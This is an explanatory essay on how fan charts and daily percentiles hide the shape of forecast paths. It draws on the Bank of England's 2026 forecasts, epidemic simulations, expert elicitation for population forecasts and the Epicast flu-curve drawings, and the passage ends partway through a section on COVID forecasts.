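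"Bank watchers", the economists and analysts who follow the Bank closely, had mixed reactions. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, introduces a collection of these responses. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the review "a huge missed opportunity" in the title of his contribution. Tomasz Wieladek of T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might raise the extra return investors demand for holding UK assets. In a later summary, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, Aikman and Barwell (2026) list the end of the fan chart among the main themes. They also describe a long discussion of matters the review did not address, such as whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates.

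Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argues that a fan chart based on past errors still usefully shows how wrong a forecast might be, and that surveys of uncertainty could help set the fan's width. He sees no convincing way to set its skew. Turner and Chalaux proposed a method, but its success in 2008 doesn't establish that it would work for a different kind of shock.

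In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) defends the fan chart as a reminder that single-line forecasts are fragile. He blames its poor reputation mainly on its inputs. The central forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by market prices, which has predicted them very badly over the past 20 years. He says this assumption contributed to a run of errors in the same direction between February 2025 and February 2026. When the centre is badly placed, a symmetrical fan can make an outcome near its edge look like bad luck even though it was partly foreseeable.

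### The Bank's change of course in 2026

In April 2026, while a conflict in the Middle East was disrupting energy supplies, the committee published no central forecast. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead. According to Taylor, the only recent precedent was May 2020, when the Bank replaced its central projection and fan with a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

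In Scenario A, energy prices fell back, as traders expected, and households saved more. Inflation rose to a little over 3.5% by the end of 2026 and ended the three years slightly below the 2% target. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed higher for longer, but inflation followed a similar course and ended close to 2%. Scenario C combined a larger and more persistent energy shock with stronger effects on wages and prices. Inflation peaked at over 6% in early 2027 and was still around 2.5% at the end of the three years.

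Each of these scenarios is a complete path, so a reader can see when inflation peaks and how quickly it falls. But a reader can't tell from them how likely a 6% peak is. Taylor objects to relying on scenarios alone because they cannot provide a baseline probability distribution.

Three months later, the July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) restored the central projection and presented it alongside "milder" and "adverse" scenarios. Inflation peaked at about 3.2% in the central projection, 3% in the milder scenario and 4.5% in the adverse one. The report still includes a fan chart, in a simpler form. The Bank now bases the chart's width on forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic, and no longer uses skew to express the committee's view of the risks.

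This addresses the complaint about mixing statistics with opinion, but removes information. The committee said in July that the risks to inflation were tilted upwards. The scenarios showed this tilt but the fan did not, since only the scenarios included an adverse path that lay much further from the centre than the milder one.

Energy prices rose sharply between July and November. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the central projection peaked at 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027, higher than July's adverse scenario for the same quarter. That scenario had at least described a path of roughly this shape, whereas a fan based only on past errors could not reflect a change in the risk of an energy shock.

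### A cycle that looks flat

Each vertical slice of a fan chart is a marginal distribution for one date, so even a perfectly calibrated chart doesn't show how the values on different dates are related. The continuous lines at the edges of the fan join percentiles that the forecaster has worked out date by date, and don't represent possible paths.

Take a danger that rises and falls in a regular eight-year cycle, between 1 above its average and 1 below. A forecaster knows the size and length of the cycle but has no idea where in the cycle it is today. The value in year t is

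sin(2πt/8 + φ),

where the phase φ is equally likely to be any angle. Whatever t is, the whole expression in brackets is then equally likely to be any angle as well, so every date has the same distribution. The median is 0 and the middle half of the probability lies between −0.71 and 0.71. The 95th percentile is the sine of 81 degrees, or 0.99, because the sine is higher than that only between 81 and 99 degrees, which is 5% of the circle. By symmetry the 5th percentile is −0.99.

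The fan chart therefore shows a flat line at 0 with flat bands around it. Someone who planned from it would expect no change, yet every possible path rises to 1 and falls to −1 once every eight years. The chart is flat because the forecaster's ignorance of the phase is constant. A forecaster who can't tell which year will be dangerous draws a smooth hazard curve for the same reason.

Very different processes can produce the same flat fan chart. Instead of cycling, the value might settle permanently at a random level, or jump to an unrelated level every year. If those levels come from the same distribution as the cycle's values, all three fan charts are identical. The table gives the chances of some events over eight yearly readings.

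| How the value moves | Above 0.71 in at least one year | Above 0.71 in both year 1 and year 5 | Above 0.71 in all eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year cycle, unknown phase | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One random level for ever | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| New random level each year | 90% | 6% | 0.002% |

A hospital that can cope with one bad year in eight but would close after eight bad years in a row needs to know which pattern it faces. More precise percentiles for each year would not help it tell the two apart. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that the separate distributions for each year (the marginals) do not determine the joint distribution across years. This applies to every fan chart, whether it comes from a committee, a crowd or a forecasting model.

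A fan chart also doesn't show how much an early surprise should change the later forecast. The cycle and the world of yearly jumps have the same chart. But in the cycle, anyone who learns today's value and whether it is rising can calculate the entire future exactly, while in the world of yearly jumps the same information doesn't help predict later values.

### How often will inflation leave the fan?

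In the Bank's fan chart, inflation has a 10% chance of being outside the bands in any one quarter. A reader might also want to know the chance that it will be outside them at least once in the next three years.

The marginals only set limits on the chance that inflation leaves the fan at least once in twelve quarters. If inflation is outside the fan in either all twelve quarters or none, that chance is 10%. If departures in different quarters almost never coincide, it could be as high as 100%. If the quarters are independent, it is 72%, because the chance of staying inside for all twelve is 0.9¹², or 28%.

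The assumption of independence is wrong here. The Bank forecasts inflation over the previous year, so the figures for two neighbouring quarters share nine months of price changes and tend to move together. The chance of leaving the fan at least once is therefore probably well below 72%. Calculating that chance requires the autocorrelation, which is how strongly a value is tied to earlier ones. Aikman and colleagues test all the horizons together, but their tests don't provide the autocorrelation, because the forecasts don't specify how one quarter depends on another.

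The date when inflation returns to target has the same problem. In the November central projection, inflation reaches 2% in the third quarter of 2028, which is the first-passage time for one path. The fan around that path doesn't determine how likely an earlier or later return is.

### Epidemics with hidden peaks

In the cycle, the edges of the fan come close to the height of the peaks, but when danger arrives in a short burst, the fan can hide the height as well. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an imaginary island called Transmithaca.

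In a hypothetical example, a million people live on an isolated island while a virus spreads through the rest of the world. When the island begins to admit visitors, its epidemiologists know everything about the virus except when it will arrive. They simulate the same outbreak with many starting dates, then calculate percentiles for each day. The islanders use the resulting chart to prepare for a peak of between 2,000 and 3,000 infected people, even though every simulated outbreak peaks above 4,000.

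The error arises because only a few of the outbreaks are near their peak on any given day. In a smaller example, three outbreaks are equally likely and differ only in their timing.

| Cases in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early outbreak | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outbreak | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Late outbreak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
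| Median | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 33 | 133 | 67 | 133 | 67 | 133 | 33 |

The weekly median never exceeds 100 and the average never exceeds 133, though a peak of 400 is certain. These numbers are correct forecasts for each week, but not of the peak's height. A hospital manager who reads the highest point of the median as the likely peak would expect at most 100 instead of 400.

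Juul and colleagues then looked at simulations they had helped produce for Denmark's COVID-19 forecasts. Each set of simulated paths projected daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020 under a different assumption about social distancing. They counted how many paths had a peak above the 75th percentile for that day.

| Assumption about social distancing | Peaks above the 75th percentile for their day |
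|---|---|
| Worst case: people stop distancing | 67% |
| Moderate | 54% |
| Best case | 38% |

If each path stayed at the same percentile throughout, 25% of the peaks would be above the line that many readers would take for a fairly pessimistic forecast. Because the paths crossed, the share was higher in all three sets, and it reached two-thirds in the worst case.

The problem on the island also occurs in simulations built for real decisions, and it can be large. But these percentages come from three sets of simulations from one model, and another disease or model would give different ones. They also don't show whether the Danish projections were right about the epidemic.

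### Keeping the paths

The most direct remedy is to keep all the simulated paths and calculate everything from them. Epidemiologists usually have these paths already, because they run their model many times with different plausible values for unknowns such as the infection rate. They lose the information only when they reduce the runs to daily percentiles.

A central bank with only a fan chart has to create the paths:

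1. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for each quarter, with a chosen correlation between each number and the one before.
2. Convert each number to a percentile, so that 0 becomes the 50th percentile and 1.64 the 95th.
3. Read off the inflation rate at that percentile of the fan for that quarter. The rates for all the quarters form one path.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more.

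The paths reproduce the original fan whatever correlation between quarters the bank chooses. Two neighbouring quarters both come in above their medians in 25% of paths with no correlation, and in 43% with a correlation of 0.9. The fan contains no evidence about which correlation is right, so the bank has to choose one using past data, a model or judgement. This method also assumes that the link between quarters has a simple form, and it would not recreate the eight-year cycle unless the correlations included one.

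Once the ensemble exists, plotting a dozen of its paths over the fan takes almost no extra work. For the cycle, those paths alone would show the waves. A few hundred paths are too tangled to read, which is why the islanders' epidemiologists turned to percentiles.

### Bands that cover whole paths

Another option is to widen the bands until 90% of paths stay inside them at every date, whereas an ordinary fan contains 90% of the values at each date separately. The analyst measures how far each path is from the median at each date, in units of that date's typical spread. The largest of these distances is the path's score. The analyst then finds the score that 90% of paths do not exceed, and multiplies it by each date's typical spread to get the band's distance above and below the median.

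The extra width depends on the autocorrelation. For twelve independent quarters with normal distributions, the band has to be about 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary 90% band. If each path stays at one percentile throughout, the band need not be any wider. This kind of band suits a bank that wants to promise that inflation will probably stay within certain limits for three years. It does not reveal the cycle, because a band that contains every path runs from −1 to 1 at all dates and looks almost the same as before.

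Juul and colleagues recommend a similar band, the curve box plot. An ordinary box plot marks the middle half of a set of numbers, and a curve box plot marks the area covered by the most central half of a set of curves. Their main method for deciding which curves are central starts by picking some at random, say 50, and finding the area between the highest and lowest of these at each date. Every curve in the ensemble that lies entirely inside this area gets a point. After 100 such draws, the curves with the most points count as the most central.

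A curve gets no credit if it leaves the area for even one day, so this method penalises unusual shapes. A less strict version gives a curve credit for each day it stays inside, and the credit for a day halves with each week further into the future. Health officials who care mostly about the peak can rank the curves by peak height, with the median peak as the most central. These rankings can give different pictures of the same ensemble, and Juul and colleagues say that nobody has properly investigated their merits.

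The edge of a curve box plot still isn't the path of a single outbreak. For the three small outbreaks, the area covered by all the curves has an upper edge of 100, 400, 100, 400, 100, 400 and 100. The edge now has the right peak height, but it looks like an epidemic with three waves, and no outbreak in the set has more than one. With many possible starting dates, the edge would become a long plateau, and a hospital might hire staff for months of peak demand when the peak will last a week.

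### The chance of a long run

It is often best to calculate the probability of the outcome the decision-maker fears, without drawing a band. A hospital can usually cope with one day of very high admissions, but several weeks of them may overwhelm it. Juul and colleagues therefore count the paths that contain at least x consecutive days with at least y new patients a day. If all paths are equally likely and half of them include 20 consecutive days with at least 300 admissions a day, the probability of such a run is 50%. If some paths deserve more weight, the analyst adds up the weights of the paths that contain the run instead of counting them.

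Doing this for every combination of x and y produces a heat map. In the Danish worst-case ensemble, the chance of even one day with 200 or more admissions was under 50%, and the chance of 40 consecutive days with at least 400 was under 1%. A fan chart can't show either figure, because a run depends on several days together.

The count also distinguishes between processes that produce the same flat chart. In the eight-year cycle, every path spends two years above 0.71, then six years below it. Over a long enough period, a two-year run above 0.71 is therefore certain, and a longer run is impossible. If each path instead stays at one level forever, a run of any length has a 25% chance.

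A run is a path feature, meaning a number computed from a whole path. Other path features include the peak's height, its date and the number of separate peaks, and each can have its own probability distribution. The hospital would probably want the peak's height and date as well as the heat map, since the chance of a long run doesn't show when to expect it.

### Lining up the curves before averaging them

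Someone who wants one picture of a typical outbreak can separate its shape from its timing. The simplest method is to shift the curves so that their peaks coincide, then average them. The three small outbreaks become a single curve of 100, 400 and 100 cases, with a note that the peak is equally likely to come in week 2, 4 or 6. On Transmithaca, this would recover the one outbreak that the epidemiologists were simulating, with its peak of more than 4,000. For the cycle, the aligned average is a full-sized wave, and the uncertainty about its phase goes into a separate chart.

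Real outbreaks also differ in speed. More flexible methods stretch or compress time so that a slow rise and a fast one line up along their whole length. The analyst has to limit this adjustment, because too much can make a three-week emergency and a six-month one look alike. The difference in duration then appears in the description of timing, where a reader may miss it.

Alignment works best when all the curves have the same basic shape. If half of the simulated epidemics have one wave and half have two, there is no obvious way to match their peaks, and an average of the two kinds describes neither. It is better to sort the simulations into groups first and give the probability of each group.

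Separate charts for timing and shape can also hide a connection between the two. Late outbreaks might tend to be larger, for example because the virus arrives after people have stopped taking precautions. To estimate the chance of a large outbreak in January, a hospital then has to count the paths in the ensemble that contain one.

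## How can experts be asked how one year depends on the next?

Turning a fan chart into paths requires the correlation between years, which an analyst can estimate from a long and steady historical record. If the record is short, or something new has begun, such as a collapse in birth rates, experts have to estimate the correlation.

Asking experts directly for a correlation between years works badly. Few people have an intuition for what a correlation of 0.7 between two birth rates 35 years apart means, and their answers can be impossible. For example, an expert might say that neighbouring decades have a correlation of 0.9 but that decades twenty years apart are unrelated. If the first decade has a correlation of 0.9 with the second, and the second with the third, the correlation between the first and the third must be at least 0.62.

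Billari, Graziani and Melilli (2012), in *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions*, avoid both problems by asking only for ordinary forecasts, some of which assume a particular outcome at an earlier date. (Forecasters can do the same with yes-or-no events, where the questions form a branching tree.)

### Five answers about two dates

Suppose the quantity is a country's total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The expert answers five questions:

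1. What is your central forecast for 2030?
2. What value does the rate have only a 10% chance of exceeding in 2030?
3. If the rate in 2030 equals your central forecast, what is your central forecast for 2065?
4. If the rate in 2030 equals your high value instead, what is your central forecast for 2065?
5. If the rate in 2030 equals your central forecast, what value does it have only a 10% chance of exceeding in 2065?

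The analyst assumes that the two rates follow a joint normal distribution. A value that a rate has a 10% chance of exceeding is then 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so the first two answers give the standard deviation in 2030, σ₁. The gap between the third and fourth answers shows how much of any surprise in 2030 the expert expects to remain in 2065. The fifth answer shows how uncertain the expert would still be about the 2065 rate if they knew the 2030 rate.

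If the rate in 2030 is one standard deviation above its centre, the forecast for 2065 moves by ρσ₂, where ρ is the correlation and σ₂ the standard deviation in 2065. The correlation is therefore

ρ = (shift in the later forecast) / σ₂.

Suppose an expert's central forecasts are 1.5 for 2030 and 1.7 for 2065, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. If the 2030 rate turned out to be 1.6, one standard deviation above the forecast, the expert would raise the 2065 forecast to 1.84. The increase is 0.14, so the correlation is 0.14/0.2, or 0.7.

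The expert never has to state the 0.2. The variance in 2065 is the square of the 0.14 shift plus the square of the remaining uncertainty, about 0.143. Roughly half of that variance therefore comes from not knowing the rate in 2030, and the other half would remain even if that rate were known.

The correlation is zero if the third and fourth answers are the same. It is negative if the expert expects a rebound, for example because a wave of immigration now would leave fewer people to come later. The sign matters when planning for a total. With a correlation of 0.7, the average of the two fertility rates has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the rates were independent, it would be 0.11. With a correlation of −0.7, it would be 0.07, because a high rate at one date would tend to offset a low rate at the other.

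Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow. The analyst can correct for this by treating the "high" values as less extreme than the experts intended, for example by assuming they have a 25% chance of being too low instead of 10%. This nearly doubles the standard deviations but leaves the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't help if the experts misjudge how long surprises last.

The normal distribution also limits what an expert can express. A low rate in 2030 has to lower the later forecast by as much as an equally surprising high rate would raise it, and the remaining uncertainty has to be the same in both cases. An expert who thinks a crash would make the following decades much harder to predict cannot express that. Billari and colleagues mention skewed distributions as a more complex alternative.

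### What Italian demographers answered

In their first application, Billari and colleagues used the official scenarios of ISTAT, Italy's statistical office, in place of an expert. They treated ISTAT's high scenario for 2050 as the forecast ISTAT would make if its high scenario for 2030 came true. This gave a correlation of 0.81 between fertility in 2030 and in 2050. Nobody at ISTAT had supplied that figure, and reading the scenarios this way guaranteed that the correlation would be positive.

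The forecast was much narrower than one based on the errors of past forecasts. With migration held fixed in both, the 90% range for Italy's population in 2050 was about 11 million people wide under the new method and 30 million under the error-based one. The two methods had fairly similar fertility correlations, at 0.81 and 0.71, but their standard deviations for fertility in 2050 were 0.29 and 0.88. Putting the error-based figures for fertility and life expectancy into the new method widened its range to about 21 million. Even if experts are asked good questions about dependence, the forecast range will be too narrow if the spread at each date is too small.

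*Stochastic Population Forecasting Based on Combinations of Expert Evaluations* (Billari, Graziani and Melilli, 2014) reports a survey that put questions like the five above to 30 Italian demographers. The survey received 14 sets of answers on fertility and immigration, and 16 on life expectancy and emigration. The paper gives the implied figures for three of the demographers. The last column here is each correlation multiplied by that expert's standard deviation for 2065.

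| Expert | Central fertility rate, 2030 | Central fertility rate, 2065 | Correlation | Shift in 2065 forecast if 2030 is one standard deviation high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.53 | +0.22 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.56 | 0.03 | almost none |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.53 | −0.12 |

Their central forecasts are close, but the first expects a surprise to last, the second expects it to vanish and the third expects it to reverse. There was a similar pattern across the whole panel, which a statistical model sorted into two groups with almost identical average forecasts for fertility. The groups differed mainly in their correlations, which for fertility were 0.48 and 0.17, so they would have appeared to agree in a survey that asked about each date separately.

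Such answers are hard to combine. The preferred model gave an overall correlation of 0.38, but other versions gave figures from 0.27 to 0.57. The plain average for the three experts in the table is 0.01, which fits only the second expert. It may be better to simulate a third of the paths from each expert's answers, so that the ensemble contains lasting surprises as well as reversals.

The demographers' answers led to a central forecast of 55.9 million Italians in 2065, with an 85% range from 48.5 to 63.3 million. The range for 2030 was 59.8 to 63.5 million. Revised figures based on the 2011 census then put the population at 59.4 million in 2012, already below the range for 2030. The method had treated the starting population as known, and any error in it carries over into every later year.

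Some answers may also have been inconsistent. The published table gives one expert's immigration forecast a standard deviation of −87.41. A standard deviation can't be negative, though the figure could be a misprint. *Towards Stochastic Forecasts of the Italian Population* (Billari and colleagues, 2014), an account of the same experiment, discusses problems in collecting the opinions and ways to prevent inconsistencies.

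### Smooth paths and irregular ones

The five answers cover two dates, but a population forecast needs a birth rate for every year. Billari and colleagues draw one straight line from today's rate to the 2030 rate and another from there to the 2065 rate, so each path can change direction only once, in 2030.

Earlier forecasts of this type often used expert estimates for a single future date. Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov helped to develop this approach in *Probabilistic World Population Projections Based on Expert Opinion* (1996). In its simplest version, experts give a distribution for the birth rate at the end of the forecast. A computer draws a value from that distribution, connects today's rate to it with a smooth path, and repeats this many times.

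These paths spread out from one point and never cross, so a path that is above the middle one next year stays above it to the end. The error in one year determines the error in every other year, so the correlation between any two years is exactly 1.

In *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts* (2004), Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li compared such paths with those from a stochastic process, a rule that adds a new random shock each year. They began with an imaginary population forecast over 50 years. Its growth started at 2.8% a year, and the forecaster expected about 2% at the end, with a 90% chance of between 1% and 3%. The stochastic version followed the rule

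growth this year − average = ρ × (growth last year − average) + new shock.

Both versions had the same long-run average and spread, so only the link between years differed. In the stochastic version, with ρ at 0.9, the paths were irregular and often crossed.

The difference matters because a population's size after t years depends on the sum of t growth rates. If each year's error has variance σ² and the errors are perfectly correlated, their sum is t times one error, so its variance is t²σ². If the errors are independent, good and bad years partly cancel and the variance is tσ². If the correlation fades as the years get further apart, as it does in the stochastic version, the variance also eventually rises in proportion to t, but it is higher than with independent errors.

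The table shows the standard deviation of the summed growth rates, in percentage points, if each year's growth has a standard deviation of 1.

| Years | Perfectly correlated | Correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring years | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 27.8 | 7.1 |

In this table, the uncertainty about each year's growth is the same every year. On smooth paths to an end value, that uncertainty starts near zero and grows, so the uncertainty in the total is smaller at first but catches up quickly. Tuljapurkar and colleagues found that the stochastic version usually has the larger variance early in a forecast.

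They then made two forecasts of the US population from 1997 to 2096. In the smooth version, the range for fertility in 2096, 1.6 to 2.2 children per woman, came from official scenarios. The stochastic version used a process fitted to data from 1933 to 1996, which includes the baby boom. The average forecasts were often close, but the stochastic one had a far wider range for total population, even in the early years. Most of the extra width seems to come from the larger swings in fertility.

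The paths also differed in how strongly later values depended on early ones. An important figure for pensions is the ratio of people over 65 to people aged 20 to 64. On the smooth paths, this ratio still had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with its starting value after 90 years. On the stochastic paths, the correlation had fallen to about 0.3 after 25 years. A government that planned from the smooth paths would expect an unusually heavy pension burden early on to last for the rest of the century.

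Lee and Tuljapurkar had developed the stochastic method, and they deliberately compared it with a simple version of the rival method. The narrow range for US fertility came from the official scenarios. Lutz and colleagues had used a much wider range for North America, already 1.4 to 2.3 for the forecast year 2010. In 2001 they made the paths less smooth by adding a random component to each. Tuljapurkar and colleagues called this a substantial advance but did not test it.

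### Growth and coal prices in South Africa

Anyone who adds random movements to a path must still decide how long each movement lasts. *Expert elicitation of autocorrelated time series* (Durbach, Merven and McCall, 2017) presents a protocol for obtaining such paths from experts and applies it to South Africa's economic growth and coal prices up to 2050.

The paths were inputs to a model of the country's energy system, which calculated greenhouse gas emissions for each combination of inputs. The model needs full paths because one year of expensive coal may hardly affect which power stations get built, whereas fifteen such years could change the whole system.

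Puig (2015), in *Uncertainty in greenhouse-gas emission scenario projections*, describes an elicitation on economic growth with two experts, each in a separate one-day workshop. Before giving any numbers, the experts considered what different growth rates would require. Growth at the time was between 2% and 3.5% a year, and a simple economic model suggested that reaching 6% would require almost doubling the investment rate, which was highly unlikely in the short term.

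The team had planned to ask about growth in the single years 2020, 2035 and 2050, but both experts preferred to give average growth over three periods: 2015–2020, 2020–2035 and 2035–2050. The team then used algorithms to turn the averages into annual series.

The experts' choice is sensible, since hardly anyone has a view about growth in 2035 in particular. But the analyst can't work out from the averages alone how long a slump within a period would last. The results also depend heavily on who the experts were, since there were only two. *UNEP CO2 Uncertainty* (Durbach, Merven and colleagues, 2021) describes projecting to 2050 as "extremely, perhaps impossibly, complex".

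### Why neighbouring years don't reveal a cycle

Irregular paths are more realistic than smooth ones, but a process in which each year depends only on the year before has no tendency to swing back. In the stochastic version of the imaginary population, the correlation between years s apart is ρˢ. If ρ is positive, the correlation falls towards zero as s grows and never becomes negative.

A cycle needs a longer memory. Take a danger whose distance from its average in year t is

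x(t) = 1.2x(t−1) − 0.8x(t−2) + noise.

The first term carries this year's level forward, and the second pushes against last year's level. Suppose the danger has been at its average and a shock lifts it by 1. Without further shocks, it rises to 1.2 above average the next year, falls to about 0.74 below average in years four and five, and peaks again at 0.52 above average in year eight. The cycle lasts about 7.5 years, and each wave is about 43% as high as the last. New shocks keep the cycle going, so real paths show waves of uneven height and length.

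An elicitor might ask an expert only about neighbouring years. The expert says, correctly, that if one year is above average by some amount, the next will probably be above average by two-thirds of that amount. The elicitor then builds a model in which each year keeps two-thirds of the previous year's departure from the average.

| Years apart | Correlation in the cycle | Correlation in the one-year model |
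|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.53 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −0.64 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

If the danger is one standard deviation above average this year, it has about a 20% chance of being above average in four years, but the elicitor's model gives 58%. A health service that relied on the model would keep its emergency staff through the trough and might well let them go before the next peak.

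Also asking the expert what to expect four years after a high year would have exposed the mistake. The elicitor has to choose the gap carefully, because the correlation at two years is zero, and an expert who said so would seem to be describing a risk whose dependence on past years fades quickly.

Asking about widely spaced dates causes a similar problem. The third Italian demographer expected a high birth rate in 2030 to be followed by a low one in 2065. That could mean half of a 70-year cycle, one and a half turns of a 23-year cycle, or a single rebound with no cycle.

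The elicitor could also ask for next year's value given both this year's and last year's. In principle, the answers would yield the 1.2 and the −0.8, but small errors in them would change the forecast a lot. If the answers implied 1.4 instead of 1.2, the period would be 9.4 years instead of 7.5, and after two cycles the predicted peak would be nearly four years late.

### Asking about the shape directly

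Experts who believe in a cycle probably know its length better than they know any correlation. An elicitor can ask them about the movement itself:

- Does the danger tend to come in waves, and if so, how long is it from one peak to the next?
- If nothing new happened, how high would the next peak be compared with the last?
- How often does the danger jump suddenly, and by how much?
- After a jump, how long does it take for half of the increase to disappear?

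The first two answers are enough to set the terms of the cycle. If the period is P years and each wave is d times as high as the last, let r = d^(1/P). The process is then

x(t) = 2r cos(360°/P) x(t−1) − r² x(t−2) + noise.

If an expert expects a peak every eight years, each half as high as the last, the analyst can model each year's expected deviation from the long-run average as 1.30 times the previous year's deviation minus 0.84 times the deviation from the year before that. If the expert thinks the period could be anything from six to ten years, the analyst can draw a different period for each simulated path.

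Experts need to be asked about jumps separately because correlations can't distinguish jumps from gradual drift. Suppose that about once every ten years an attack method suddenly becomes popular and adds 100 attacks a month, and that half of the remaining increase disappears every three months. The correlation between neighbouring months is then 0.79. A series that drifts gradually up and down and never jumps can have the same correlation, average and variance.

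Billari and colleagues' numerical questions don't cover periods, jumps or recovery times, and it is unclear how accurately experts could answer them. The wording may also encourage people to describe a cycle they don't believe in, so "no regular pattern" has to be an easy answer to give. People already tend to see links between successive values. In Harvey and Reimers (2011), participants' forecasts reflected differences in autocorrelation between series, but participants implicitly assumed that even unrelated values were positively correlated. An expert's belief in mild persistence is therefore weak evidence for it. Expecting a reversal goes against this tendency, so it may be more informative.

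### How much experts can be expected to answer

Billari's method needs five answers for two dates. If every date can depend on all earlier ones, k dates require k(k + 3)/2 answers, which is 65 for ten years and 665 for the 35 years to 2050. Assuming that each year depends only on the one before cuts the ten-year total to 29, but this assumption made the cycle disappear. Adding a second quantity also requires more answers, because two quantities at two dates have 14 unknowns (four averages, four standard deviations and six correlations).

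Few experts will put up with this kind of questioning. Only about half of the Italian demographers responded, although they were asked about just two dates. In a more elaborate Mexican exercise, run alongside South Africa's, nine experts spent three days forecasting economic growth. According to Puig, the South African team would have needed too many resources to use the Mexican method for all eight of its quantities.

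For most purposes, a reasonable compromise is to ask for a central value and a range at two or three dates, one conditional question across a gap that matters to the decision, and the four questions about shape, which makes perhaps fifteen answers for one quantity. The analyst can then simulate a dozen paths and show them to the expert. The software that Durbach and colleagues published with their protocol generates and plots such paths. An expert who could not have given a value for a correlation may see at once that the runs of bad years are too short, or that a slump never follows a boom. The analyst can then change the persistence or the period and draw the paths again.

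## What happens when people draw the whole curve?

An expert who can see that a simulated path looks wrong can also draw a better one. The expert doesn't have to state any correlations or percentiles, and a single curve shows when each peak comes, how high it is and how long it lasts. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) had people draw curves for American flu seasons on a website called Epicast.

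### Continuing a flu curve by hand

Each week, volunteers saw the current season's curve so far, with past seasons in the background, and drew the rest of it. The curve showed the percentage of patients with flu-like symptoms (a fever with a cough or sore throat). Volunteers could draw it for the whole country and for each of ten regions. They couldn't see each other's drawings. In 2014–15, 48 people drew 5,487 curves, and the next season, 23 people drew 3,833. The volunteers ranged from experts in public health or statistics to laypeople, and the experts were slightly more accurate on average.

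The crowd's prediction of the flu level was within 10% of the true value just under half the time one week ahead, and about a quarter of the time four weeks ahead. Predictions two to four weeks ahead were least accurate when the predicted week turned out to be the peak. Accuracy on the peak's date and height improved sharply between five and two weeks before the peak, which is late for a hospital that needs months to hire nurses. Even the last known point on the curve could be wrong, because some clinics report late. One region's figure for a week in January 2015 was 6.2% at first, 5.6% a week later and 5.0% in the end.

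Farrow and colleagues compared Epicast with four statistical systems. One of them, ArcheFilter, lined up the peaks of past seasons, averaged the curves, then shifted and scaled the result to fit the current season. Epicast had the smaller error in most comparisons with each system, and its advantage was clearest in forecasts one to four weeks ahead. For the peak's date and height, ArcheFilter and six of the individual volunteers were each closer than Epicast more than half the time. Epicast was still among the winners of the official US flu forecasting contest in both seasons.

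Drawing curves worked less well for chikungunya, since forecasters had no earlier epidemics in the Americas to use as a guide. Twelve experts drew 2,530 curves of cumulative cases as the virus spread through the region in 2014 and 2015. Fewer than a third of the combined predictions were within 10% of the true count one week ahead, and over half were off by more than 50% ten weeks ahead. Past seasons are available as a guide for flu, but Farrow and colleagues think that displaying them pulls the drawings towards a typical season, which would almost certainly do harm in a pandemic.

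### Measuring the peaks before combining the curves

Farrow and colleagues measured the height and date of the peak on each drawing, then took the median height and the median date, rather than averaging the drawings. If three volunteers had drawn the three small outbreaks whose peaks didn't show in the fan chart, the median height would be 400 cases and the median date week 4. Each drawing contributes its full peak height, whichever week the peak is in, so disagreement about timing can't lower the median height.

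But the combined answers may not match any one person's curve. If three people draw peaks of 6% in week 2, 3% in week 4 and 4% in week 6, the median date is week 4 and the median height is 4%, but the only person who chose week 4 expected a peak of 3%. Anyone who needs the date and height together should keep the drawings as a path ensemble.

To get probabilities, Farrow and colleagues centred a bell-shaped distribution (a Student's t) on the median answer and set its width from the standard deviation of the volunteers' answers. This uses disagreement to measure uncertainty, although they acknowledge that it often doesn't. If everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that next week's flu level will be the same as this week's, they all draw the same line. The distribution is then very narrow, even though every volunteer sees a 40% chance of a different level.

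The missing uncertainty can be large. Suppose the volunteers' best guesses for the peak's height have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each volunteer's own uncertainty about the height has a standard deviation of 2 points. If we pick a volunteer at random and then draw a height from that person's beliefs, the standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points, whereas Epicast's method would use 1 point.

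A bell curve also can't represent a crowd split between two predictions. If eight people expect the peak in week 2 of the year and eight expect it in week 8, the curve centres on week 5 and gives weeks 4 to 6 a probability of about 36%, though nobody expected the peak then. Problems like these may help explain why the statistical systems almost always gave better probabilities than Epicast for the peak's date and height.

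Asking each person for three or four curves, with a probability for each, would capture some of their private uncertainty. But it would mean more work, and Farrow and colleagues already blame tedium for the number of volunteers who dropped out. They considered giving each person a random subset of the regions, which would leave time for extra curves.

### Forecasting cases or forecasting contagion

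Forecasters can also state their uncertainty directly. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked 32 people to forecast one to four weeks ahead, though typically only about six contributed to any one forecast. An app showed the latest figure repeated into the future with a range around it, and participants adjusted the median and the width of the range for each week.

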